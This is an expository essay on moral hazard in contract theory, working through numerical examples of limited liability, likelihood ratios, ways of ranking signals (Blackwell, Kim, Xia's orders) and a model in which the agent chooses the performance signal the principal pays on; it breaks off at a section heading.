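# Moral hazard when the agent chooses the signal the principal sees

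## Hidden effort, limited liability and the signal a contract pays on

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies agreements between people who have different information. One of its central problems is moral hazard, which arises when a principal, such as an employer, cannot see an agent's effort even though that effort affects the outcome. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, gives the examples of an insurance company that cannot watch how carefully a policyholder guards against theft, and a plantation owner who cannot check how hard a sharecropper farms. Because the principal cannot see effort, they have to base pay on something that effort influences, such as the size of the harvest.

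Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly by fixing what the principal can observe and asking which payment rule is best. In many jobs, though, the two sides also have to settle what to measure. A brand that hires a social media influencer could pay by the view or by the sale (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*). *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) gives the example of football clubs and players, who bargain over which statistics will trigger a bonus. In its model and a few related ones, the agent chooses the measure, and the question is which one the agent would pick.

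### The standard model

In Dütting and colleagues' version of the usual model, the agent chooses among several effort levels. Each level has a cost, which the agent bears, and determines how likely each possible output is. The principal receives the output. The principal first announces a contract, which lists a payment for each possible output. The agent then chooses an effort level, output arrives, and the principal pays the amount listed for it.

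The principal and the agent are both risk neutral, meaning that they care only about averages. The agent's payoff is the expected payment minus the cost of effort, and the principal's payoff is expected output minus the expected payment. Adding the two payoffs cancels the payment and leaves the surplus, which is expected output minus the cost of effort. The first-best effort is the effort that maximizes this surplus. A contract can therefore change the surplus only by changing what the agent does.

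A contract induces a particular effort only if it satisfies the agent's incentive constraint, which requires the expected payment minus the cost of effort to be at least as large under that effort as under any other. By convention, when two efforts tie, the agent takes the one the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would break the tie that way. The principal finds the cheapest contract that satisfies the constraint for each effort, then picks the effort that leaves the most after payment. The principal implements the effort that the agent chooses under that contract.

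Another assumption is limited liability, which means that no payment can be negative. The principal can therefore withhold a bonus but cannot collect a fine. Because one of the effort levels costs nothing, the agent can always accept the contract, choose that level and lose nothing.

Hidden effort can be expensive for the principal even without limited liability. Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, a set of lecture notes from Toulouse, starts with an agent who dislikes risk. Pay that varies with output is worth less to this agent than steady pay with the same average, and the principal has to make up the difference. If the agent is risk-neutral, that cost disappears, and limited liability is what makes hidden effort expensive. Combining risk neutrality with limited liability also keeps the arithmetic easy, and Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, calls the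 combination a workhorse assumption of contract theory.

### Where the agent's rent comes from

Mahzoon and colleagues open with about the simplest example that has all these parts. The agent chooses high or low effort, and output is 1 or 0. High effort always yields 1 and has a cost that the paper writes as a letter, set here to 0.4. Low effort is free and yields 1 with a probability that is also a letter in the paper, set here to 0.2. The surplus is 0.6 under high effort and 0.2 under low effort, so high effort is the first-best.

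If the principal could see effort, she could get high effort by offering 0.4 for it and nothing for low effort. Rasmusen calls such an offer a forcing contract. The agent breaks even and the principal keeps 0.6.

Now suppose the principal sees output exactly, and nothing else. This is full disclosure. Write *b* for the bonus after output 1. An agent who works ends up with *b* − 0.4, and an agent who shirks can expect 0.2*b*, so the incentive constraint is

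*b* − 0.4 ≥ 0.2*b*, which gives *b* ≥ 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The smallest bonus that induces high effort is 0.5. The principal keeps 0.5, and the agent gains 0.1 after the cost of effort. The principal would get only 0.2 by paying nothing and accepting low effort, so it is better to pay the bonus.

A bonus of 0.4 covers the cost of effort but is too small to make the agent work. At that bonus, an agent who works ends up with zero, while one who shirks gets 0.08 on average from lucky successes. Each extra 0.01 of bonus adds 0.01 to the expected payoff from working but also 0.002 to the payoff from shirking, so the gap closes by only 0.008. The two payoffs are equal at a bonus of 0.5, where each is 0.1. Since an agent who works must get at least as much as one who shirks, the agent earns a rent of 0.1, which is the amount left after subtracting the cost of effort and the outside option (here zero).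 Ray derives the general formula for two effort levels, in which the rent is the cost of effort times the chance of success under low effort, divided by the increase in that chance from high effort. Here that is 0.4 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.1.

If the principal could fine the agent, the principal could remove the rent by lowering both payments by 0.1. The agent would then receive 0.4 after output 1 and owe 0.1 after output 0. The gap between the payments would still be 0.5, so the agent would still work but only break even, and the principal would keep the full 0.6. *Providing Certainty* (2026) gives the general logic of the standard model: without limited liability the agent earns no rent, because the principal can lower the wage at every output. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026), a paper on paying people to run control systems such as power grids, has formulas that give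 the same two payments for these numbers and a risk-neutral agent.

An agent who works always succeeds in this example, so the threat of a fine would be enough to make the agent work, and nobody would ever pay it. Limited liability rules out that threat. Output 0 still proves that the agent shirked, but the principal can only withhold the bonus. Ray justifies assuming limited liability by pointing out that no employee could pay a fine of 500 million euros. Dütting and colleagues add that the assumption excludes trivial and unrealistic solutions.

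The rent can also lead the principal to give up on worthwhile effort. If the cost of high effort rises to 0.7, the surplus from high effort is 0.3, still above the 0.2 from low effort. But the bonus now has to be 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, which leaves the principal 0.125, less than the 0.2 from paying nothing. With a success chance of 0.2 under low effort, high effort is efficient at any cost below 0.8, but the principal pays for it only up to a cost of 0.64. Between those two costs, both could be better off with high effort, but limited liability rules out the contract that would achieve this.

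### Separating the evidence from the revenue

In the standard model, output is both the principal's revenue and the evidence on which the principal pays the agent. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, call this a dual role. The two roles can conflict even when the principal sees only output. Ray gives an example with three output levels. An agent who works produces the lowest output one time in ten and otherwise the highest. An agent who shirks produces the lowest output nine times in ten and otherwise the middle one. The middle output brings in more revenue than the lowest, but only a shirker produces it. If fines are possible, the best contract therefore pays less after the middle output than after the lowest.

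In models of signal choice, output still goes to the principal, but pay depends on a separate message. Xia has in mind a firm that has too many projects to follow each closely and relies instead on an accounting system or a scoring scheme. Babichenko and colleagues mention long projects, where the quality of the work becomes known only at the end and pay has to depend on something earlier. Mahzoon and colleagues add that the principal may see output, but the parties have agreed to base pay on something else.

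A signal, or information structure, is a rule that gives the probability of each message for each output. With two outputs and two messages, "high" and "low", two numbers describe it completely: the chance of a high message after output 1 and the chance of a high message after output 0. Full disclosure is the pair 1 and 0. (In Babichenko and colleagues the message may depend on effort directly. Mahzoon and colleagues let effort affect the message only through output, which is more restrictive.)

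A garbling of a signal is a new signal made by adding noise to the original's messages or merging some of them, without looking again at the output. Suppose a lenient auditor reports every success and a quarter of the failures as high. This is a garbling of full disclosure, as is every other signal about output. An agent who works still gets a high message for certain, but the probability that an agent who shirks gets one rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

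To see what the noise does to pay, compare how probable the high message is under each effort. Its likelihood ratio is its probability under low effort divided by its probability under high effort, the effort the principal wants. The ratio is 0.2 under full disclosure and 0.4 with the lenient auditor. (Some papers, Dütting and colleagues among them, turn the fraction upside down.) A low ratio means that the message is good evidence of work. If the principal pays a bonus only after a high message, and the alternative to working is free, the incentive constraint rearranges to

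expected payment = cost of effort / (1 − likelihood ratio).

Under full disclosure, the agent's expected pay is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, as before. Under the lenient auditor it is 0.4/0.6, about 0.67, so the agent's rent rises from 0.1 to about 0.27 and the principal's share falls to about 0.33.

The formula does not depend on how often the high message appears. Suppose a harsh auditor reports half of all successes as low and never reports a failure as high. The high message becomes half as frequent under both efforts, so the ratio stays at 0.2 and the principal has to double the bonus to 1. But the agent now receives the bonus half the time, so the expected payment is still 0.5 and nobody gains or loses. The expected payment would rise if the auditor reported some failures as high.

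With more than two outputs, the principal looks for the message with the lowest ratio of its probability under the next best effort to its probability under the best effort. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the best effort costs 2 and the next best costs 1. An outcome worth 7 to the principal has probability 5/6 under the best effort and 1/2 under the next best, a ratio of 0.6. An outcome worth 1 has probabilities 1/6 and 1/2, a ratio of 3. The optimal contract pays 3 after the first outcome. It pays nothing after the second, even though that outcome also brings in revenue, because it is evidence of the wrong effort.

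### What would the agent choose?

Suppose the agent picks the signal, the principal sees the choice and offers a contract that pays on the signal's messages, and the agent then decides how hard to work. Which signal will the agent pick? The principal sets the pay, so the agent can influence the contract only through the choice of signal. The problem would be much easier if the agent made the offer and effort were visible. Rasmusen shows that in that case the agent takes all the gains and leaves the principal with zero profit.

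Holmström's informativeness principle of 1979 holds that a further signal with new information about effort lowers the principal's cost. But a lower cost for the principal can mean a smaller rent for the agent. Mahzoon and colleagues illustrate this with the case where output equals effort, so a fully revealing signal shows the principal exactly what the agent did. The high message then never follows low effort, its likelihood ratio is zero, and the expected payment equals the cost of effort. With a cost of 0.4, the agent works, receives 0.4 and is no better off than without the job. No signal about output can be that revealing in the running example, because an agent who makes low effort still succeeds one time in five. Full disclosure is the most revealing signal available there, and the agent keeps a rent of 0.1 because low effort can still lead to success.

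An uninformative signal is no better. If the high message is equally probable under both efforts, the ratio is 1, the formula divides by zero, and no bonus makes work pay better than idleness. Xia states the general result that an uninformative signal cannot implement any costly effort. The principal has no reason to pay anything and the agent does not work, so the principal gets 0.2, the agent gets zero, and the surplus falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

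The agent can add too much noise well before that point. If the lenient auditor passes half of the failures, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.6 and the expected payment to 0.4/0.4 = 1. This payment equals the entire output, so the principal prefers to pay nothing and take the 0.2 from low effort, and the agent again gets zero. An auditor who passes a quarter of the failures gets the agent about 0.27, so the agent's best signal in this example lies between the two.

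## Which signals are best for the principal

A lenient auditor raises the agent's rent because the principal has to pay more for the same effort. How much an agent can gain this way depends on how the principal ranks signals.

### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an agent who dislikes risk and whose pay depends on output. Suppose the principal can also see a second signal, free of charge. Holmström proves that a contract using this signal can make both sides strictly better off if and only if the signal contains information about effort beyond what output already reveals. In symbols, the second signal is worthless when the probability of output *x* together with message *y* under effort *a* splits into two factors,

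*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*),

so that effort and the message never appear in the same factor. Anyone who knows the output then learns nothing more about effort from the message.

In Holmström's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The breakdown may start in a part the repairman looks after or in a part outside the repairman's control. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays more for the same running time when the fault lay outside the repairman's control.

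The proof has two halves. If the signal is uninformative, letting pay vary with it adds risk without adding incentive. The principal can replace the varying payments with a fixed sum that the agent values equally, which costs less on average because the agent dislikes risk. If the signal is informative, then for some outputs one group of messages is better evidence of work than the rest. The principal can raise pay slightly after those messages and lower it slightly after the others, keeping the average the same. This makes working more attractive, and the extra risk costs almost nothing because even a cautious person is nearly indifferent to a very small gamble. So any informative signal is worth something, however noisy. Holmström remarks that even the most casual supervision can benefit both parties. This result does not give the size of the gain, which the principal would need to know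 before paying for monitoring.

Holmström's argument covers only small departures from the effort the principal wants, a shortcut that economists call the first-order approach. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb drop this shortcut in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2019). They describe a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that will probably fail. Hours in the office are evidence about shirking, but if the manager's real temptation is the pet project, which also requires coming to work, paying for hours achieves nothing. They therefore ask for a globally informative signal, one that affects the likelihood ratio of every alternative effort.

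Even a globally informative signal can be worthless. In an example from Chaigneau and colleagues, working costs the agent 1, and there are two ways to shirk, both free. Output is either a success or a failure, the message is either 0 or 1, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4 if the agent works. One kind of shirking halves the probability of a success with message 1 but doesn't change the probability of a success with message 0. The other kind does the reverse. If the principal moves pay towards message 1, the first kind of shirking becomes less attractive and the second becomes more attractive by the same amount. Since both temptations are equally strong to begin with, the principal gains nothing from this and leaves the message out of the contract. Such exact ties are exceptional. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that if the principal cannot get the effort with a flat wage,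 a globally informative signal has value for all parameters except a set of measure zero.

Limited liability creates a more common exception. In the example from Dütting and colleagues, an outcome with a likelihood ratio of 3 earns the agent nothing. If a further report split these cases into some with a ratio of 2 and others with a ratio of 5, it would be informative about effort, but the principal would still pay nothing in either case. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal can be worthless because the contract leaves no room to adjust payments in response. It gives the example of a credit rating that reflects managers' effort only when a firm defaults. Lenders are already taking as much as they can by then, so the rating would not change what they receive.

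### Blackwell's order

The informativeness principle compares a signal with the same signal plus more information. A principal choosing between two accounting systems needs a way to compare signals when neither contains the other. David Blackwell provided one in the early 1950s, now called Blackwell's order, which ranks one signal above another if the second is a garbling of the first. He proved that this holds exactly when every decision maker does at least as well with the first signal, whatever the decision.

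In 1983, as Xia recounts, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed that a Blackwell-better signal never raises the cost of implementing a given effort. A principal with the better signal can add random noise to turn it into the worse one, then use the best contract for that noisier signal. The agent faces the same chances of each payment as under the worse signal, so the agent chooses the same effort. If the agent dislikes risk, the principal can pay less on average by replacing each random payment with a sure payment that the agent values equally.

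That last step fails if effort changes how the agent feels about risk. *Information and Incentives* (Gjesdal 1982) gives an example in which the principal knows nothing about effort, yet both sides gain when pay is random. An example with invented numbers shows how randomness can help the principal. Suppose an agent who works values a payment *t* at *t* − 1, while an agent who shirks values it at √*t*. The agent will work for a sure payment only if it is at least about 2.62. Now suppose the principal tosses a coin and pays 0 or 4. An agent who works values this at 2 − 1 = 1, and one who shirks values it at half of √4, which is also 1, so the agent is willing to work for an average of 2. The coin contains no information, so Blackwell's order ranks it equal to a signal that always gives the same message, but the principal strictly prefers the coin. The results below all assume that effort doesn't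 change the agent's attitude to risk.

Blackwell's order also leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Xia gives an example with three signals about a project with two possible outcomes, which I will call success and failure.

| Signal | Messages after success | Messages after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | high 0.7, low 0.3 | high 0.3, low 0.7 |
| Patchy | high 0.4, blank 0.5, low 0.1 | high 0.1, blank 0.5, low 0.4 |
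| Graded | strong high 0.4, weak high 0.3, weak low 0.2, strong low 0.1 | strong high 0.1, weak high 0.2, weak low 0.3, strong low 0.4 |

The steady signal is right 70% of the time. The patchy signal is blank half the time and right 80% of the time when it isn't blank. Neither is a garbling of the other. The graded signal is better than both, because the principal can turn it into the steady signal by ignoring the difference between strong and weak messages, or into the patchy signal by treating weak messages as blank.

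### Comparing the spread of likelihood ratios

Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, ranks signals by how much their likelihood ratios vary. Suppose the effort the principal wants guarantees success and the alternative guarantees failure. The steady signal then has a likelihood ratio of 3/7 after a high message and 7/3 after a low one. Weighted by each message's probability under the effort the principal wants, the ratios average 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 1. The average is 1 for every signal whose messages can all occur under that effort, because each weighted ratio equals the message's probability under the other effort, and those probabilities add up to 1. Such signals can therefore differ only in how widely their ratios spread around 1.

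A mean-preserving spread of a distribution adds variation without changing the average. For example, the patchy signal has a ratio of 1 whenever it is blank. The graded signal replaces that with 2/3 in three cases out of five and 3/2 in the other two, which still average 1. Kim proves that the signal whose ratios are more spread out in this sense is at least as good for the principal, under quite general assumptions about the agent's preferences. The criterion agrees with Blackwell's order in this two-output example, but Kim shows that it can rank more signals in general.

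*Ranking of information systems in agency models* (Fluet and Demougin, 2001) gives an equivalent condition based on how strongly effort shifts a cumulative distribution. If the principal in the example sets a standard that 40% of successes pass, counting the best messages first, the patchy signal lets through 10% of failures and the steady signal about 17%. If 70% of successes have to pass, the figures are 40% and 30%. Neither signal ranks above the other, because that would require letting through no more failures at every standard.

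Such ties are common in practice. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* reports that Kim's criterion can seldom rank two auditing policies, and offers an extension that often can, given a further assumption about the agent's preferences. *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems* shows that when limited liability binds, a signal can be better for the principal without meeting Kim's criterion. In its two-outcome model, which signal is better depends only on the likelihood ratio of the high outcome and on how much effort raises the chance of that outcome.

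### Xia's three orders

Holmström suspected in 1979 that only Blackwell's order could compare signals in general. In 1982 he still called it an open question whether agency problems require the full order. Xia's answer depends on which payments the principal can make.

Xia starts from the amount the agent can expect to receive after each output, averaging over the messages. For an agent who dislikes risk, this amount is expected utility instead of money. Two contracts that give the agent the same expected amount after every output lead to the same effort, even if they use different signals. Xia therefore tests whether every contract written on one signal can be matched by a contract on another that gives the agent the same expected amounts. Each of Xia's orders applies this test with a different limit on payments.

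**The column space order** allows any payments, including fines. Xia writes a signal as a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each message. Its column space is the set of expected payments, one for each output, that contracts can produce. One signal dominates another in this order if and only if it can implement every effort that the other can, whatever the agent's costs and preferences. With two outputs the order is nearly trivial, since any informative signal can reward success more than failure. It matters more with three, where a scoring scheme that gives good and excellent work the same score cannot reward an agent for turning good work into excellent work. The order does not compare costs in general, except when the agent is risk-neutral and has no limited liability. The principal can then take back all the rent, so every effort the signal can implement costs the same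 as it would if effort were visible.

**The conic span order** allows only payments of zero or more. It applies when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, as in the models of signal choice. Xia proves that one signal is at least as cheap as another in every such problem if and only if it dominates the other in this order.

The patchy signal dominates the steady one here, although Blackwell's order does not rank them. The following matrix shows how to use the patchy signal to replicate any contract based on the steady signal. Each column corresponds to one message of the steady signal and gives the payments that replace a payment of 1 after that message.

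| | Steady high | Steady low |
|---|---|---|
| Patchy high | 4/3 | 0 |
| Patchy blank | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Patchy low | 0 | 4/3 |

After a success, a payment of 1 for a steady high message is worth 0.7 on average, and so is its replacement (0.4 × 4/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.7). After a failure, both are worth 0.3. The second column works the same way. Limited liability allows the copy because none of the entries is negative. The matrix is not a garbling, though, because its rows add up to 4/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Each row of a garbling has to add up to 1, since every original message has to turn into some new message.

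The agent now chooses effort *a* between 0 and 1, where *a* is the probability of success and *a*² is the cost. The principal wants *a* = 1. A small cut in effort from that level saves the agent 2 per unit of probability, so expected pay must be at least 2 higher after success than after failure. With the steady signal, a bonus *b* for a high message creates a gap of 0.4*b*, so the bonus has to be 5 and the expected payment is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. With the patchy signal, the gap is 0.3*b*, so the bonus rises to about 6.67, but the principal pays it less often and the expected payment falls to about 2.67. Paying after a blank message would be a waste, since blanks are equally common after success and failure.

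The steady signal cannot match this, because to copy the cheaper contract the principal would have to pay 25/6 after a high message and fine the agent 5/6 after a low one. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio of the best message, which is 1/4 for the patchy signal and 3/7 for the steady one. How often that message appears does not matter, as with the harsh auditor. For the same reason, the graded signal is no cheaper than the patchy one when the agent is risk-neutral. Its extra messages are weaker evidence than the strong high message, so the principal would not pay a bonus after them. With more than two outputs, the principal may need to pay bonuses after several messages, but only those with the most extreme likelihood ratios.

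The conic span order can still leave two signals unranked, because it has to hold for every problem at once. For a single risk-neutral problem, Demougin and Fluet (1998) show in *Mechanism sufficient statistic in the risk-neutral agency problem* that, under a weak convexity condition, a two-valued statistic can summarize everything relevant in a signal, which gives a complete ranking of signals.

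**The zonotope order** allows payments between zero and a fixed cap. A zonotope is the geometric shape formed by the expectations that such payments can produce. The order applies when the agent is risk-neutral and the principal also has a limited budget. Xia proves that it also applies to the full class of moral hazard problems, including those with risk-averse agents. A very large payment may add little to a risk-averse agent's utility, and a large enough fine would make the agent refuse the job, so useful rewards are effectively bounded on both sides. Chen (2025) studies the same order under the name linear Blackwell order.

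The cap removes the patchy signal's advantage. If the steady contract already pays the maximum after a high message, matching it with the patchy signal would require a payment of 4/3 of the maximum. Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose the agent values a payment *t* at √*t* and the principal still wants *a* = 1. The expected payment is 17.5 with the steady signal and about 17.8 with the patchy one, because the patchy signal relies on a larger and rarer bonus. With the graded signal, it falls to about 15.5, because the principal can pay about 33.7 after a strong high message and 6.7 after a weak one, which exposes the agent to less risk.

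The orders are nested. A Blackwell-better signal is better in the zonotope order, a zonotope-better signal is better in the conic span order, and a conic-span-better signal is better in the column space order. The example shows how the verdicts change:

| Order | Verdict on the three signals |
|---|---|
| Column space | all three are equal |
| Conic span | patchy and graded are equal, and both beat steady |
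| Zonotope | graded beats both, and steady and patchy are unranked |
| Blackwell | same as zonotope |

The last two always agree when there are only two outputs, but they can differ when there are three. Xia reproduces an example, due to Bertschinger and Rauh, in which one signal identifies the output half the time and is otherwise blank, while a second signal always rules out one of the two outputs that did not occur. The first is at least as good for the principal in every moral hazard problem. But someone whose task is to name an output that did not occur would prefer the second, because it guarantees success. Blackwell's order ranks one signal above another only if it is at least as good for every decision problem, including this task, whereas the principal only sets one payment after each message. So, to answer Holmström's question, agency problems do not, in general, require all of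 Blackwell's order.

The conic span, zonotope and Blackwell orders coincide when the dominating signal has no redundant messages, meaning that the columns of its matrix are linearly independent. Each contract can then be copied in only one way. In particular, a contract that always pays 1 can only be copied by always paying 1, so each row of the copying matrix adds up to 1 and the matrix is a garbling. This argument doesn't apply to the patchy signal, which has three messages for two outputs and therefore has linearly dependent columns.

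### What a worse signal does to the agent

If effort is fixed, its cost is too, so a risk-neutral agent gains anything extra that the principal pays. At *a* = 1 effort costs 1, so the agent keeps 2.5 with the steady signal and about 1.67 with the patchy one. More generally, moving to a worse signal in the conic span order never hurts an agent with limited liability who ends up making the same effort.

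The principal may respond to a better signal by asking for a different effort, but this does not change how the principal ranks signals. Xia shows that the orders that rank signals by cost also rank them by profit, because a principal who gets a better signal can always keep the old effort and pay no more for it. The agent, however, may be worse off with the better signal.

Better information does not always encourage effort. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) studies contracts that pay nothing unless output passes a threshold. If the threshold is high, the agent needs some luck to pass it. Reducing the noise in output makes that luck rarer, so the agent has less reason to work.

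In Xia's example, worse information can only reduce effort. To induce an effort level *a* below 1, the principal must make the agent's expected pay 2*a* higher after success than after failure. With the steady signal, this takes a bonus of 5*a*, which the agent receives with probability 0.3 + 0.4*a*, so the expected payment is 2*a*² + 1.5*a*. By the same calculation, the expected payment is 2*a*² + 0.67*a* with the patchy signal and 2*a*² with full disclosure.

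Suppose a success is worth 6 to the principal and a failure nothing. The principal then asks for full effort under all three signals, and the agent does best with the steady one. If a success is worth only 3, the principal asks for an effort of 0.75 under full disclosure, about 0.58 with the patchy signal and about 0.38 with the steady one. After the cost of effort, the agent keeps about 0.56 under full disclosure, 0.73 with the patchy signal and 0.70 with the steady one. The agent is still paid the most for any given effort under the steady signal, but the principal now asks for so little effort that the agent is better off with the patchy one.

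## The game in which the agent picks the signal, and why two messages are enough

An agent who picks from a short list of signals sometimes prefers a less noisy one to the noisiest, because a principal with poor information may ask for less effort. Mahzoon and colleagues work out which signal the agent would choose if it could design one from scratch.

### The order of moves

1. The agent chooses a signal, which consists of a list of messages and the probability of each message after each output.
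2. The principal sees the signal and offers a contract, which sets a payment of zero or more for each message.
3. The agent sees the contract and chooses an effort.
4. Output arrives, with probabilities that depend on effort, and goes to the principal. A message arrives, with probabilities that depend on output, and the principal pays the amount listed for it.

Otherwise the model is the standard one, with finitely many efforts and outputs. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each choice must be the best one available at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. We find it by working backward, starting with the effort the agent would choose under each signal and contract. Then, for each signal, we find the cheapest contract for each effort and the effort that leaves the principal the most. Finally, we compare what the agent gets from different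 signals.

The agent receives what the principal pays, so the agent wants a signal that makes some effort expensive to induce. But the principal must still prefer inducing that effort to every alternative, including paying nothing and accepting the effort the agent provides for free. Because that option is always available, no signal can push the principal's profit below what it brings in.

### Commitment, and why pay cannot depend on output

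The agent can commit to a signal but not to an effort. In the running example, suppose the agent has chosen the lenient auditor who passes a quarter of the failures, and the principal has offered a bonus of about 0.67. If the agent could now switch to an auditor who passes everything, the agent would collect the bonus without working. A principal who expected this would offer nothing, and the agent would end up with zero. The agent therefore does better by committing to the signal.

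Mahzoon and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the signal is a performance measure written into an employment contract. Both sides know how it works when they sign, and courts make such contracts hard to break. This defense is more convincing for a public statistic, such as goals scored, than for an internal score that the agent can influence after signing.

In the model, the principal also cannot base pay on output. Otherwise the principal would ignore the message, pay on output and leave the agent with the usual rent of 0.1, whatever signal the agent chose.

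The restriction is natural when results arrive long after payday, although a patient principal could postpone the pay. Mahzoon and colleagues also allow for a principal who can see output but has agreed to base pay on something else. That requires an odd split of bargaining power, in which the agent can impose a measure the principal dislikes but the principal still sets the size of the bonus.

### The best signal in the two-output example

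In the running example, high effort costs 0.4 and always succeeds, while free low effort succeeds one time in five. Suppose the signal always sends "high" after output 1 and sends it with probability *r* after output 0. An agent who works always gets the high message. An agent who shirks gets it with probability 0.2 + 0.8*r*. The bonus *b* must therefore satisfy

*b* − 0.4 ≥ (0.2 + 0.8*r*)*b*, which gives *b* ≥ 0.5/(1 − *r*).

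The principal pays the smallest such bonus as long as this leaves at least the 0.2 that low effort brings in for free.

| *r* | Bonus needed | Principal's profit | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.20 (pays nothing) | 0 |

The agent's payoff rises from 0.1 at *r* = 0 to 0.4 at *r* = 0.375 and then drops to zero. At the peak, an agent who shirks gets the high message exactly half the time. Slightly more noise would push the required bonus above 0.8, and the principal would stop paying for effort.

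No other signal gives the agent more, however many messages it has. The surplus is at most 0.6 and the principal can always secure 0.2, so the agent can get at most 0.4. At *r* = 0.375 the principal is indifferent between the two efforts, and the equilibrium requires the principal to choose high effort. If the principal chose low effort when indifferent, the agent could choose an *r* just below 0.375 and get almost as much.

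As with the harsh auditor, only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. The agent would do just as well by sending the high message after 50% of successes and 18.75% of failures.

The best amount of noise depends on the cost of effort. For a cost *c*, the principal is indifferent when *r* = 1 − *c*/0.64. If effort costs 0.1, the agent wants an auditor who passes about 84% of failures, because when effort costs little, it takes a lot of noise before the principal gives up all the gains. If effort costs 0.6, the agent wants an auditor who passes only about 6%. Above 0.64, no signal helps the agent, because the principal won't pay for high effort even under full disclosure, and noise would only raise the payment required.

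### Turning a contract into a point

With two possible efforts, one likelihood ratio measures how good a message is. With three or more, a message can be strong evidence that the agent resisted one temptation but no evidence that they resisted another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a salesperson covers two regions and makes at most one sale, which is worth 3 to the principal in either region. Covering only the south is free because the salesperson lives there.

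| Effort | Cost | North sale | South sale | No sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| South only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| North only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Covering both regions yields a surplus of 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, compared with 1.5 for covering only the south and 1.4 for covering only the north, so it is the first-best effort. Suppose the agent wants to implement it.

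Mahzoon and colleagues represent each message by a vector with one entry for each effort. The entry is one minus the message's likelihood ratio, comparing that effort with the wanted one. The entry for the wanted effort itself is always zero, so the example needs only two numbers per message. Under full disclosure they are:

| Message | Entry for south only | Entry for north only |
|---|---|---|
| North sale | 0.75 | 0 |
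| South sale | 0 | 0.75 |
| No sale | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A positive entry means the message is evidence against that way of shirking. A sale in the north is good evidence that the salesperson did not neglect the north, but no evidence about the south.

Now take any contract. Let *W* be the expected payment when the agent makes the wanted effort, and let *α*ₛ be the share of *W* that comes from payments after message *s*. If the agent switches to effort *i*, the part of the expected payment that comes from message *s* changes in proportion to the likelihood ratio of *s*. Adding up the parts gives

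expected payment under effort *i* = *W* × (1 − *ℓ*ᵢ),

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the average of the messages' entries for effort *i*, weighted by the shares *α*ₛ. A contract therefore comes down to an amount *W* and a point *ℓ*, and that point is a weighted average of the messages' vectors.

For example, suppose the principal pays 1 after a north sale and 2/3 after a south sale. A salesperson who covers both regions has an expected payment of 0.4 + 0.267 = 0.667. North sales account for 60% of this, so the point is 0.6 × (0.75, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0.75) = (0.45, 0.30). The formula gives an expected payment of 0.667 × 0.55 = 0.367 for covering only the south and 0.667 × 0.70 = 0.467 for covering only the north, which matches a direct calculation from the table of probabilities.

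The agent prefers the wanted effort, with cost *c*\*, to effort *i*, with cost *c*ᵢ, if

*W* × *ℓ*ᵢ ≥ *c*\* − *c*ᵢ.

The left side is the pay the agent would lose by switching, and the right side is the cost the agent would save. In the example, the expected payment must be at least 0.3/*ℓ*₁ to keep the salesperson from covering only the south, and at least 0.2/*ℓ*₂ to prevent covering only the north. The principal therefore wants both *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ to be large. Under full disclosure, the available points (*ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂) form a triangle with the three messages at its corners. The best point is (0.45, 0.30), where both requirements equal 0.667, so the contract in the last paragraph is the cheapest. The principal keeps 2.4 − 0.667 = 1.733, more than the 1.5 from paying nothing, and the agent's rent is 0.367.

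Paying only for north sales corresponds to the corner (0.75, 0). It would fail however large the payment, because the salesperson could drop the south, save 0.2 and lose no pay.

Mahzoon and colleagues' Lemma 1 extends this calculation to every effort the principal might buy, since the agent has to know what the alternatives would cost the principal. For a costly effort *j*, the cheapest expected payment is the smallest value, over all available points, of

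(1 − *ℓ*ⱼ) × the largest value of (*c*ⱼ − *c*ᵢ)/(*ℓ*ᵢ − *ℓ*ⱼ) over efforts *i* with *ℓ*ᵢ > *ℓ*ⱼ.

The first factor converts *W*, which measures pay under the wanted effort, into pay under effort *j*. The second factor is the smallest *W* that stops the agent from switching to an effort with lower expected pay.

Some points are unavailable because large payments can also lead the agent to choose too much effort. For example, if a message has probability 0.5 under effort *j* and 0.6 under an effort that costs 0.05 more, any bonus above 0.5 makes the agent choose the costlier effort. Efforts with higher expected pay therefore limit how large *W* can be, and the principal can use only points where this upper limit is at least as high as the minimum.

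The lemma as printed also includes efforts with *ℓ*ᵢ = *ℓ*ⱼ, which would mean dividing by zero, so the inequality has to be strict. The principal also has to avoid points where a cheaper effort ties with *j*, because the agent would earn the same expected pay from the cheaper effort.

### Which sets of points the agent can choose

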